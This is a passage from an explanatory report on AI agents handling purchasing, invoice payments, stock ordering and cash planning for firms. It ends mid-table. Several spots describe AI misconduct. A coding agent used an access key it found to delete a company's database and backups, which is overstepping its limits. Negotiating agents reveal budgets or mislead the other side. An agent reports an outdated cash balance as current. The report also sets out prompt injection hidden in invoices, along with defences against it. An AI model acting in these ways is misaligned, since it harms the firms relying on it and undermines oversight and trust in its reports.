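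The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. The two models' deals averaged 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale with a midpoint of 4. A purchasing manager who reads a polite, sensible-looking negotiation may also miss that the agent overpaid, so comparing the price with other quotes makes more sense. Anthropic sells both models and gains if customers choose the more expensive one, but Liang and Xu found a similar advantage among OpenAI's models.

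One agent in the experiment bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Nobody had told it what he owned. A purchasing agent can make the same mistake if it can't see what is in the warehouse or what a colleague ordered yesterday.

Telling an agent how much it may spend can also weaken its bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer agents were told to get the lowest price they could, but they bargained less as their budgets grew. Average discounts varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. The study tested models up to o3 and GPT-4.1, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a firm could give the agent a target price and keep the real ceiling in separate software, where the agent can't disclose it. Agents also sometimes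 mislead the other side, as a later section discusses.

### Paying twice, or paying the wrong company

Duplicate payments are common even without agents. Trustmi (2026) examined a year of records from one global company that already checked for duplicates. It found about 85 probable duplicate invoices, and in 59 cases the company had paid both copies. The second payments came to about $560,000, or roughly $9,500 each. Trustmi calls these cases probable, so a few may have been legitimate. It also sells payment-security software, so it benefits from making the problem look large.

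In 61% of the cases that the company paid twice, the two invoice numbers differed. An added letter or a changed format was enough to make the second invoice look new. Eight in ten had gone through the usual matching with a purchase order. Matching should stop a duplicate, because one delivery of 96 units justifies paying for only 96 units. But it fails if the software doesn't mark those units as already billed, or if a large order still has enough unbilled units to cover the second invoice.

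An agent could catch many duplicate invoices by noticing that two invoices have the same date, amount and goods. It could also create duplicates. If the accounting system rejects invoice 1047 because the number is already in use, an agent that treats the rejection as a formatting problem may enter it as 1047-A. An agent may also send a payment twice if the connection fails before the bank replies. Payment software can prevent these repeated payments by giving each payment a unique reference and refusing to process the same reference twice.

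Untidy records can also cause a payment to go to the wrong supplier. Suppose the furniture maker has two entries for Hartley Fittings, one with an old bank account. An agent may choose the old entry and prepare an invoice that looks correct. ITWeb advises firms to clean up their supplier records before switching on an agent, because it will prepare wrong invoices as quickly as correct ones.

Overpayments often start as simple data errors, such as an extra zero or an invoice in euros that the firm pays in dollars. Trustmi attributes 20% of the value affected by errors across all the payments it monitors to data entry and another 20% to currency mismatches. Checking against the order would stop most of these errors, provided the software compares the currency as well as the number.

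### Payment fraud by email

In the United States, victims reported losing $3.05 billion in 2025 to business email compromise, in which a criminal breaks into or imitates a business email account and asks for money (FBI, *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). That was 10% more than the $2.77 billion reported in 2024, but only slightly more than the $2.95 billion reported in 2023. The average loss across the 24,768 complaints in 2025 was about $123,000.

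These are reported losses, so the true total is probably higher. But they include losses by individuals, such as a senior citizen in Missouri who sent $1.3 million to a false account while buying a property. AI seems to have played a small part in the reported cases. The security company SOCRadar cites an FBI figure of just over $30 million for AI-related business email compromise, about 1% of the total. But victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email, and PYMNTS Intelligence's *AI Fights Back* says the AI fraud tactic companies encounter most often is AI-written messages impersonating suppliers.

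Reporting a fraudulent payment to the bank quickly can help recover the money. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in transfers from several types of fraud and got banks to freeze 58% of the money. Recovery can also depend on luck. A city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudster, and its bank was able to recall the money because the FBI had flagged the same receiving account a month earlier, in the Missouri case.

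The three-way match should catch a false invoice for hinges that nobody ordered. It gives much less protection against a false invoice for advice or a software subscription, because the warehouse has nothing to count. For services, a firm can require an order number and ask the employee who requested the service to confirm that the firm received it.

In another common fraud, somebody poses as an executive and demands an urgent payment. An agent that accepts instructions by email can judge them only by the text and the sender's address, and a criminal can fake the text and send it from a stolen account. The firm can avoid this by having executives approve payments only in a system they sign in to. Official-looking documents aren't proof either. A later section describes a forged board document that people used on an agent running a newsroom's shop.

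Changed bank details are the hardest to catch because everything else about the purchase may be genuine. The furniture maker did order the runners, 96 arrived, and $1,152 is the right amount, but the account number is false. The match still passes, the thief gets the money, and the furniture maker still owes its supplier $1,152.

OnlyCFO's *How I'd Use AI to Commit Fraud* describes a firm that almost fell for such a request. The sender claimed to be a bookkeeping company that worked for one of the firm's suppliers, and copied in two people who supposedly worked there. The message included a bank letter, a forwarded email chain in which the supplier approved the change, and a phone number for anyone who wanted to check.

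An agent that compared all of these would have found that they agreed, because the fraudster had supplied every one of them, including the phone number. To confirm a change of bank details, a member of staff has to call a number that the firm had on file before the request arrived. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that number. Otherwise a fraudster could send new contact details first and new bank details a few days later, and the firm would call the fraudster to check.

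### Instructions hidden in invoices

Fraudsters usually have to deceive a person, but prompt injection lets them target the software instead, for example by putting instructions to the accounts system in an invoice. A clerk who read those instructions would probably find them odd. A language model receives the invoice and the firm's own instructions as text in the same input, and may not keep them apart. The injected instructions may also be in a part of the file that people never see. *Project Deal* lists prompt injection among the new security risks of commerce between agents, although its own marketplace wasn't designed to test for it.

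The main defence is to treat every document as data rather than as instructions. The firm can restrict the model that reads invoices to filling in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, order number, invoice number, quantity, price and total. Ordinary software then compares the form with the order and the warehouse count. If the invoice passes and a person approves it, a separate payment program sends the money to the account in the firm's record of the supplier, never to an account number taken from the invoice.

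A malicious invoice can make the first model fill in the form wrongly. But the order and the warehouse count don't come from the invoice, so a false quantity or price should fail the match. The model also can't send money, because it has no access to payments.

Supplier correspondence is harder to protect, because an email explaining a problem, such as four missing drawer runners, doesn't fit into fixed fields. An agent that reads such emails can safely draft replies for a person to send, but it shouldn't also be able to change supplier records or approve invoices. Spending caps and lists of approved payees, which a later section explains, can limit the damage if these measures fail.

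The approval also needs protection. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes firms that keep approval outside the agent and tie it to an exact amount, recipient and account. If a manager approves $1,152 for Hartley Fittings and the agent then changes the account number, the approval no longer applies. According to the article, excessive authority is a bigger danger than invented facts, because an agent that breaks segregation of duties gives an attacker a single target.

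### Few verified losses so far

There appear to be very few verified public cases from 2025 and 2026 of an agent paying a firm's money to a fraudster or the wrong supplier. Agents in experimental shops have lost money, but mostly through poor trading, which a later section covers.

The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Few firms let agents release payments, and those that lose money this way have little reason to announce it. Official figures wouldn't show these losses separately either, because the FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and has no category for payments made by an agent.

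In 2026, a coding agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* bases its account on posts by the founder, Jer Crane. He said the agent ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task, found an access key stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data. Nothing limited what the key could do, and the deletion required no confirmation. The agent later wrote an apology listing the rules it had broken, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation without any reliable knowledge of why it acted.

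The same thing could happen with a key to a bank account. A firm may believe that its agent can't make payments because nobody gave it a payment tool, even though it can read a shared folder that contains a working key.

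## Ordering stock and allocating equipment and materials

A firm has to decide how much to buy and when, and who gets what when there isn't enough. Good formulas for ordering stock are decades old and cost almost nothing to run, and there is still little evidence that language models do better than a well-chosen formula. The models look more promising for writing rules that ordinary software then follows.

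### How much to buy

Suppose the furniture maker sells wooden stars at a Christmas market and can order them only once. Each star costs the firm $4 and sells for $10, and the firm can get $1 for each one left over in January. The firm loses $6 in profit on every sale it misses because it ordered too few, which is called the underage cost, or Cu. It loses $3 on every star left over, which is called the overage cost, or Co.

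To find the best order, think about adding one more star to an order of q stars. The extra star earns Cu if demand turns out to be higher than q, and loses Co if it doesn't. If F(q) is the probability that demand is q or less, the extra star is worth buying as long as

Cu × (1 − F(q)) > Co × F(q)

The firm should stop adding stars when the two sides are equal, which happens when

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

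Here the ratio is 6 / (6 + 3), or 2/3, so the firm should order enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting all demand. If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, which is 100 + 0.43 × 20, or about 109 stars.

The best order depends heavily on the costs. If the stars cost $8 and leftovers were worthless, Cu would be 2, Co would be 8, and the best order would fall to about 83. Small errors in the order size reduce profit only slightly. At the original prices, an order of 109 earns about $535 on average and an order of 100 earns $528, but an order of 150 earns $450.

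### When to buy, and whose job goes first

The firm buys hinges all year, so it also needs a reorder point, the stock level at which it places the next order. Suppose a delivery takes a week, and the workshop uses 100 hinges in that time on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the firm reorders when it has 100 left, it will run out before the delivery arrives about half the time. If it reorders at 133, it will run out about 5% of the time. The extra 33 hinges are its safety stock.

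A related rule, called base stock, sets a target for stock on the shelf plus stock on order. If the target is 300 hinges and the firm has 180 on the shelf and 70 on order, it orders 50 more. A buyer who forgets the 70 on order would order 120.

Allocating scarce equipment needs a different calculation. Suppose two jobs are waiting for the workshop's only cutting machine. A set of cabinets would earn $2,000 and take 20 hours, while some shelving would earn $1,500 and take 10. If the machine is always busy, the shelving should go first, because it earns $150 an hour, compared with $100 for the cabinets.

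A firm can automate stock decisions in three main ways:

| Design | How it sets an order | Given the same records twice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Puts a demand forecast and a few costs into an equation | Gives the same order | A reasonable forecast and somebody to set the costs |
| Learned policy | Runs the records through a model trained on many products' sales histories | Gives the same order until the next retraining | A great deal of sales data and specialist staff |
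| Language-model agent | Reads the records and written instructions, then works out an order | May give a different order | Very little setting up |

### Policies learned from sales data

The best evidence on learned policies comes from two very large online retailers. Both used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network repeatedly makes decisions in a simulation and adjusts to improve the results.

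Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained an ordering policy on Amazon's records. They tested it on 80,000 products over 19 later weeks and compared its profit with the maximum possible with perfect knowledge of the future. Starting from the same stock, the learned policy earned 79% of that maximum, while a version of the formula above that allows for delivery times earned 65%. But a formula with a better adjustment for delivery times earned 74%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap without any learning.

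Amazon then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Stock was about 12% lower under the learned policy, give or take six percentage points, and revenue didn't measurably change. This is solid evidence from real operations, but the control group used the weaker formula, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the saving a better formula would have achieved.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes other early research in which these methods matched good rules of thumb on some standard problems only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than specialised policies. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) got better results at Alibaba by building the base-stock rule into the policy. The neural network sets a target stock level, and subtraction turns that target into an order. This discourages obvious mistakes, such as placing a large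 order for a product that already fills the warehouse.

In tests on Alibaba's past data, removing the built-in structure from the learning method raised the share of days out of stock by 10 percentage points and increased the time stock was held by about six days. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Amazon researchers Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) also build known properties of good ordering into the network.

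Alibaba first tried its policy on a group of imported products chosen because their stock levels were a problem. Their stock sold 9.5 days sooner, but products chosen for this reason often improve anyway. The rollout in April 2025 gives better evidence of the policy's effect. Compared with a simulation of the old methods in the same month, stock sold one day sooner for imported products and two days sooner for domestic ones, while products ran out about as often as before. Since October 2025 the policy has handled all restocking of the goods Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

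Alibaba estimates that the change cut 350 million yuan from a stock worth 5 billion, saving 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. At the same rate, a furniture maker with $500,000 of stock would save about $1,330 a year, and it would have far too little data for training, since Alibaba trained the test version on 50,000 product histories. Most small firms should therefore keep using a formula to order stock.

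### Language models as inventory managers

A language-model agent needs no training on the firm's data, which makes it much easier for a small firm to try. The early tests are discouraging. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave three models a single-order problem like the one about the stars, once with a high profit margin and once with a low one. These were the average orders when every level of demand within a range was equally likely:

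| | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| Low margin | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |

Like the models, people order too little of a profitable product and too much of an unprofitable one. But the models barely adjusted their orders to the margin. GPT-4 reduced its order by only seven units when the best order fell by 150.

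The figures are consistent with demand ranging from 0 to 300. If so, ordering more than 150 units of the low-margin product loses money on average, so all three models would have made a loss. The average human order of 134 would have earned about 38% of the possible profit. On the high-margin product, GPT-4's mistake would have cost only about 4% of the profit. A firm that tried the agent only on its most profitable products could easily miss the problem.

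*AIM-Bench* (2025) tests for two likely causes over 20 rounds: ordering too close to average demand, and ordering too close to the previous round's demand. The first can't fully explain GPT-4's orders, because the model ordered more than the average demand of 150 both times.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. A firm can test its own agent by giving it the same request twice with different costs and checking whether the order changes by the right amount. It can also avoid the problem by having the agent collect the costs and the forecast, then using a formula to calculate the order. Long simulations of vending businesses, covered in a later section, also test stocking, but in combination with pricing and bargaining.

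### Why delays make orders swing

When a firm's supplier has suppliers of its own, a small change in what customers buy can cause a much larger change in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop sells four crates of beer a week and keeps three weeks' worth, or 12 crates, on the shelf and on order, because deliveries are slow. One week it sells eight. If the shop assumes that demand has doubled for good, it now needs 24 crates and has four left, so it orders 20.

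The wholesaler sees orders jump from four to 20. If it reasons the same way, it orders 68, and the distributor above it orders 260. The next week the shop orders only eight. The wholesaler now has far more stock on the way than it needs, so it orders nothing.

Shorter delays reduce the swings. If each business needed only one week's stock, the same reasoning would produce orders of 12, 20 and 36. Keeping the target fixed would remove the swings, because each business would order exactly what it had just sold. However, it would have less protection if demand really had doubled.

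Business schools teach stock ordering with the beer game, in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order without talking to each other, and only the shop sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks. The players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and they try to keep the total cost down.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the players with language-model agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, keeping demand, instructions and rules the same in every run.

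| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without extra help, Qwen-3 4B cut costs by 77% and GPT-5 mini by 33% compared with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Long and colleagues raised the saving to 80% by adding better instructions, shared information and a budget cap. The percentages are rough, because the 77% figure implies an average student cost of about 6,900 and the 33% figure implies about 5,900. On either figure, GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's.

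Students are a weak benchmark, although Long and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers played about as well. The experiment didn't compare the agents with a stocking formula. In one version, customers bought exactly four units every week, so a base-stock rule with a fixed target would have ordered four every week in every run. The agents' orders still varied from run to run, and the variation grew over time and towards the factory.

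Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. That suggests a fault in how the agents reason about stock, since random errors would mostly have cancelled out. Long and colleagues found that the agents overreacted to unfilled orders and overlooked goods already on the way, like the buyer who forgets the 70 hinges.

Capping each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand worked better. In Long and colleagues' tests, the cap lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Their paper is inconsistent about the saving for Qwen-3 4B, giving 22% in one place and 3% in another, but the cap cut the cost of that model's worst run by 45%. A real firm would find the cap harder to set because it doesn't know the season's demand in advance.

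Sharing information had a less predictable effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which letting human players see each other's stock reduced the swings without eliminating them. Giving the agents the same kind of information helped little and often made the swings worse. Telling them the current week's customer demand helped every model, but adding five weeks of history and analysis made the stronger models do worse than they did with that week's figure alone. A firm should therefore test what information it gives an agent instead of giving it every available record.

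### Letting the model write the rule

A language model can also help with stock and equipment without making the individual decisions. The best-documented case is in Google's data centres, where a program called Borg decides which computer runs each job. This is a packing problem. A computer that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processor is idle, so assigning jobs poorly wastes capacity.

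Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how a system built on the company's Gemini models improved Borg's scheduling. The models propose new versions of a program, and automated evaluators run and score them. The system stores the results in a database and bases its next proposals on the promising programs. For Borg, this process produced a short scheduling rule in ordinary code. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

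Both figures are Google's own, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. But the design has clear advantages for oversight. Google DeepMind notes that people can read the code, predict what it will do, find faults in it and install it easily. The same design would help with stock. Suppose the furniture maker places 200 orders a month. If an agent decides each one, a manager has 200 decisions to check, and can't infer much about the last from the first 199. If the agent writes an ordering rule instead, the manager can check the rule once, test it on last year's records before spending any money, and go back to the old rule if it fails. No language model is running when the order goes out, so hidden instructions in a supplier's email can't change it.

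A firm can test a new rule for ordering stock against past demand, because its orders usually have little effect on what customers want. Madeka and colleagues did this at Amazon. A workshop's agent could write a rule for ordering hinges, and a separate program could calculate how often the workshop would have run out last year under that rule and how much stock it would have held. A manager would compare those figures with the current rule's and decide whether to switch. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that program, or it could get a bad rule approved by changing the test.

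A faulty written rule makes the same mistake every time it applies, whereas an agent's mistakes may be scattered. Past records also can't show how a rule will cope with something new, such as a supplier's factory closing for two months. An agent could still help by finding news of the closure and proposing a longer delivery time for a person to approve before the rule uses it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics firm FM Logistic used the system to improve its routing by 10.4% over an already well-tuned method, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. If the two figures describe the same routes, those routes totalled about 145,000 kilometres a year before the change, which seems to be a small part of the firm's work.

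### Records that disagree with the shelf

Every design above relies on the stock record, which can be wrong in ways that software can't detect. Suppose the record shows 150 hinges, but somebody threw out a damaged box and the shelf is empty. The reorder point is 133, and nobody can take hinges from an empty shelf, so the record stays at 150 and the software never orders more.

A better model won't fix this, because the mistake is in the record. But the record also shows two days without any use, when the workshop normally uses about 20 hinges a day, and that should prompt somebody to go and count them. A simple rule can raise that alert. An agent could also find a message about the damaged box, but a person still has to look at the shelf.

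Sales records can mislead even when the stock count is right, because they show what customers bought and not what they wanted. Suppose the furniture maker has 10 stools in its online shop and sells out on Wednesday. The record shows sales of 10, although customers might have bought 16 that week with enough stock. Software that forecasts from sales alone will order too few again. Surveys cited by Madeka and colleagues suggest that only 15% to 23% of shoppers will wait for an out-of-stock item, so most of the missed sales are lost.

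Amazon estimates the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 200 visits led to 10 sales while the stools were in stock, and another 120 people visited after they sold out, the firm probably missed about six sales. Alibaba makes a similar estimate from the time of day the stock ran out. A firm that sells over a counter has no page visits to count, so its staff would need to note what customers ask for.

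### Targets that leave something out

An agent or a learned policy can also cause harm by doing exactly what the firm asked, if the target leaves out something the firm needs. Suppose the furniture maker tells an agent to reduce the money tied up in stock. Lowering the reorder point for hinges from 133 to 100 removes the safety stock and frees $264 at $8 a hinge. This saving appears in the accounts before the stoppages occur, but the chance of running out before each delivery rises from 5% to 50%. If running out costs the workshop $500 in lost work, the average cost per delivery rises from $25 to $250.

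Alibaba faced this trade-off in its tests. One policy it rejected held stock for 2.8 days less than the policy it chose, and would have looked better on that measure alone. But the share of days on which products were out of stock was 2.2 percentage points higher. Alibaba had decided beforehand that avoiding one percentage point of stockouts was worth about two extra days of stock, so the extra stockouts outweighed the reduction in stock. Xie and colleagues explain that Alibaba uses these two measures because the costs of understocking (Cu) and overstocking (Co) are hard to estimate in practice, especially when nobody can see the sales a firm has missed.

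Targets for a single department cause similar trouble. In the beer game, Long and colleagues also trained each of the four agents to reduce only its own costs, and the whole chain cost more than it did with no training. A purchasing agent judged on storage costs alone could likewise save the warehouse money but leave the workshop idle.

Rules for sharing equipment can also be unfair. A rule that always gives the cutting machine to the job with the highest profit per hour will put shelving ahead of cabinets. If shelving orders keep coming, the cabinet customer will wait forever, and so will anyone who needs a free warranty repair, because it earns nothing. The firm can prevent this by adding a limit, such as no job waiting more than ten working days. Someone at the firm has to see the need for a limit in advance, because profits will look good without one.

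## Planning cash and setting budgets

Agents can help a firm predict its cash and explain where its money went, but deciding what to do with the money is harder for them. In two simulations published in 2026, most of the models went bankrupt or finished with less cash than they started with, and some agents failed by doing almost nothing.

### From a forecast to a commitment

The furniture maker budgets $60,000 a year for metal fittings, or $5,000 a month. For April, it planned to buy 625 fittings at an average of $8, but it bought 700 at $8.40 and spent $5,880. Accountants call the $880 difference a variance. The higher price explains $280 of it, and the extra 75 fittings explain the other $600. A spreadsheet can calculate this, but an agent that also reads the sales records could add that the workshop used more fittings because it sold more cupboards, which would make the overspending a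 good sign.

The firm spent $5,000 a month on fittings from January to March and $5,880 in April. If April was unusual and spending returns to $5,000 a month, the total for the year will be $60,880. If every later month is like April, it will be $67,920. When forecasting the total, judging which of these to expect is harder than the arithmetic.

Somebody then has to decide how to respond. An agent might recommend moving $8,000 from the advertising budget to fittings, and a manager can accept, change or ignore the recommendation. The firm commits funds when it does something it can't freely undo, such as ordering 5,600 fittings at the old price of $8, enough for the remaining eight months. The order saves $2,240 but ties up $44,800, which the firm couldn't use to pay wages if cupboard sales fell in June.

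Current agents are unreliable at some of the analysis too. Snorkel AI publishes results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra has the best pass rate, 15.8%, when running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The same model passed only 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. But a bad spreadsheet does the firm little harm until somebody acts on it.

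### Why allocation is harder than analysis

Anyone can check a budget variance against the invoices and will get the same answer next week. A firm can't check an allocation this way when it makes one, because it has to commit the money before it knows the result. If it moves $8,000 to fittings, it can't also spend that money on advertising.

The results of a budget decision arrive late and are mixed with the effects of other events. If sales rise three months after the firm doubles its advertising, the reason may be the adverts, the season or the closure of a rival. The firm also never sees what the money would have earned elsewhere. It can test a stock-ordering rule on last year's demand, but not an advertising budget, because advertising is meant to change demand.

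An agent that does nothing is still allocating the firm's money, and this is easy to overlook. A supplier complains if the agent fails to process an invoice, but nobody complains if it fails to request a loan that the firm should have asked for.

### Eleven years in charge of a lender's cash

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender. Their test, EnterpriseArena, runs for 132 simulated months. The lender starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers with an average loan of $10,000, and no debt. Interest rates, share prices and other outside conditions follow real data from 2015 to 2025. Han and colleagues removed the dates so that a model couldn't recognise the pandemic and prepare for it. Profit margins, customer growth and the share of payments collected vary at random each month.

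Each month, the agent can check the cash balance, read past records, study the market or run a forecast, up to 20 times in total. It then closes the books, asks for money or waits. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts but uses the month's only action. A request for money may fail. If it succeeds, the agent gets 70% to 100% of the requested amount one to six months later.

The agent can raise money by selling shares or borrowing. Each successful sale of shares multiplies the chance that the next one succeeds by 0.75, so after three sales the chance is 42% of what market conditions alone would give. Borrowing succeeds more often but adds interest payments, and it becomes impossible once debt reaches about 1.17 times equity. Every successful request therefore reduces the firm's ability to raise money later.

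If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is

5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Han and colleagues also had two finance professionals, with more than 8 and 14 years of experience, run the lender under the same rules.

| Who ran the lender | Runs that survived | Average score | Months spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
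| Two finance professionals | 2 of 2 | $152.2M | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 5 | $78.8M | 58% |
| GLM-5 | 1 of 5 | $29.2M | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1M | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 5 | $20.0M | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 of 5 | $16.1M | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1 of 5 | $16.0M | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 5 | $0 | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0 of 5 each | $0 | 76% to 93% |

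Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16% in the March 2026 paper. That equals 8 of 50 runs, which seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's 50% survival rate isn't possible with five runs, and the spread of its scores fits one success and one failure. Including those two runs would raise the overall rate only to 17% (9 of 52).

The small number of runs matters more. Han and colleagues stress that Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the same family with more than 40 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smaller model survived four runs out of five, and the larger one survived one out of five. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so the results give a firm no good reason to prefer small models.

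These results are better evidence that most of these agents were unreliable. GLM-5 could run the lender well, but it went bankrupt in four of its five attempts. Those four count as zeros in its average of $29.2 million, so its one surviving run must have scored about $146 million, close to the professionals' average.

### What kept the professionals solvent

Most of the failures came between months 40 and 60, when outside conditions turned bad. Most of the agents had little spare cash when the downturn began. The professionals had raised most of their money in the first 20 months, and their cash peaked above $150 million. They also closed the books in 94% of months, while Qwen3.5-9B did so in 28% and GPT-5.4 almost never did.

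Han and colleagues credit both the regular closes and the well-timed requests. Getting cash early was probably more important, since the professionals looked up information only about once every five months. However, the experiment didn't test the two habits separately.

The professionals raised more per successful request than the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, but didn't have more successful requests. The reported percentages imply that each professional made four or five requests, of which about three succeeded, bringing in nearly $70 million each time. Qwen3.5-9B made about 16 requests, of which about four succeeded, for roughly $24 million each. In the simulator's formulas, the size of a request doesn't affect its chance of success, so there is no penalty for asking for more, whereas real investors would examine the amount closely.

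The score also makes raising money look better than it is. It counts borrowed cash in full without subtracting the debt, and it ignores the share of the company that new investors own. The professionals finished with an average of $136.7 million in cash, about 90% of their score, after raising $207.1 million. The average and spread of their borrowing imply that one of them borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing. The score doesn't show which approach left the owners better off, so survival is the more useful result.

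EnterpriseArena also tests only part of a finance chief's job. The agent keeps the lender supplied with cash but never divides money between advertising, staff and equipment, so the results are evidence about managing liquidity, not about setting departmental budgets. All the models tested are at least six months old, and several now have successors.

### Failing by waiting, and by forecasting

In the run that Han and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 identified the danger at the start but still failed. It made nine tool calls before its first decision and found that the lender's new loans had exceeded repayments by $52.1 million in a year. It concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. Then it ran a 12-month forecast without changing the default assumptions. The forecast showed cash doubling to $30.6 million, and the agent dropped its plan to raise money.

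Over the next 26 months the agent made only 11 tool calls and waited every time. Cash fell to $1.9 million in month 34, then recovered by luck to about $15 million. In month 57 the lender had $6.3 million, but the agent described its cash as a healthy $10.66 million, which was the balance from two months earlier. A month later it reported $6.3 million when only $550,000 was left. The lender went bankrupt in month 59.

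The test clears the agent's conversation every month and lets it carry information forward only in a notepad, so the old balances may have come from its notes. The agent also wrote that it was saving on tool calls. Checking the balance in all 132 months would have lowered the score by $660,000, less than 1% of Qwen3.5-9B's average.

In the run that Han and colleagues examined, Qwen3.5-397B ran 45 forecasts in 34 months but never opened the lender's financial records or closed the books. The forecasting tool uses whatever assumptions the agent gives it. The agent raised its assumed loan growth from 2% to 3% a month and took the better forecast as support for its plan, even though loans were actually shrinking by about 3% a month. None of the three monthly actions sets the growth rate, so the higher assumption improved only the forecast. When the agent finally asked for money, the lender had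 $261,000 left. Funds could take six months to arrive, and the lender ran out of money.

Approval rules wouldn't have stopped either failure, because they work when an agent tries to act, and these agents mostly didn't. Ordinary software can help with both problems. It can read the bank balance each morning, divide it by average monthly spending and alert a manager when the result falls below a set number of months. It can also compare last month's forecast with what happened. If a forecast of 3% growth is followed by a 3% fall, somebody should question the assumptions before the agent runs another forecast.

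Notes are still useful for recording an agent's plans and reasons, but the agent should get its current cash balance from the bank. In Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, a startup simulation with 12 models and three runs each, use of a notepad was the strongest predictor of success. GLM-5 started with $200,000 and finished with an average of $1.21 million without going bankrupt in any run, even though it survived only one run in five as a lender.

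### When to ask for money

Suppose the furniture maker has enough cash for 12 months. It can ask for funding once a month, each request has a 50% chance of success, and the money arrives up to six months after a successful request. The firm needs a successful request by month 6 to be sure the money arrives by month 12.

The chance that n requests all fail is 0.5ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

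| First request | Requests by month 6 | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 5 | 97% |
| Month 3 | 4 | 94% |
| Month 4 | 3 | 88% |
| Month 5 | 2 | 75% |
| Month 6 | 1 | 50% |

If the firm wants at least a 95% chance of getting the funds in time, it has to send the first request in month 2, when it still has plenty of cash and no obvious problem. Funds requested after month 6 might also arrive in time, because some come through faster, but the firm can't count on it.

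Old information increases the risk. Suppose the agent relies on a two-month-old balance, as GPT-5.4 did, and so plans for 12 months of cash when it has 10. If it sends its first request in the second month of its plan, it has time for three requests instead of five, and the chance that they all fail rises from 3% to 12.5%.

If the firm asks early and borrows $100,000 at 9% interest two months sooner than it needs to, it pays an extra $1,500 in interest, but its chance of running out of cash falls by about 9.4 percentage points. The early request is worthwhile if running out would cost the firm more than $16,000, which it almost certainly would if the firm missed a payroll or lost a large order.

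The example assumes that the chance of success stays the same and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Neither assumption holds in a recession, because lenders become cautious at the same time. If each request had only a 20% chance, five requests would give a 67% chance of at least one success. The firm would need 14 to get above 95%, and it doesn't have 14 months. This is why it made sense for the professionals to raise money while conditions were good, although most small firms couldn't raise nearly as much.

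### Spending the money

In EnterpriseArena the agent's main problem is getting cash, while *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how well an agent spends cash when it can't raise more. The agent runs NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash at the end. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, improving the product and paying for customer support. CEO Bench, from the company Turing, is a separate test in which agents do finance tasks using the records of one invented company.

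Customers fall into 26 groups with different budgets and standards, which the agent has to infer from sales, cancellations and complaints. The firm pays its costs at once, but the income may arrive weeks later. Competitors improve their products, customers' tastes change, and the economy rises and falls.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and reported the best run. These figures come from the revised version of July 2026:

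| | Runs that went bankrupt | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
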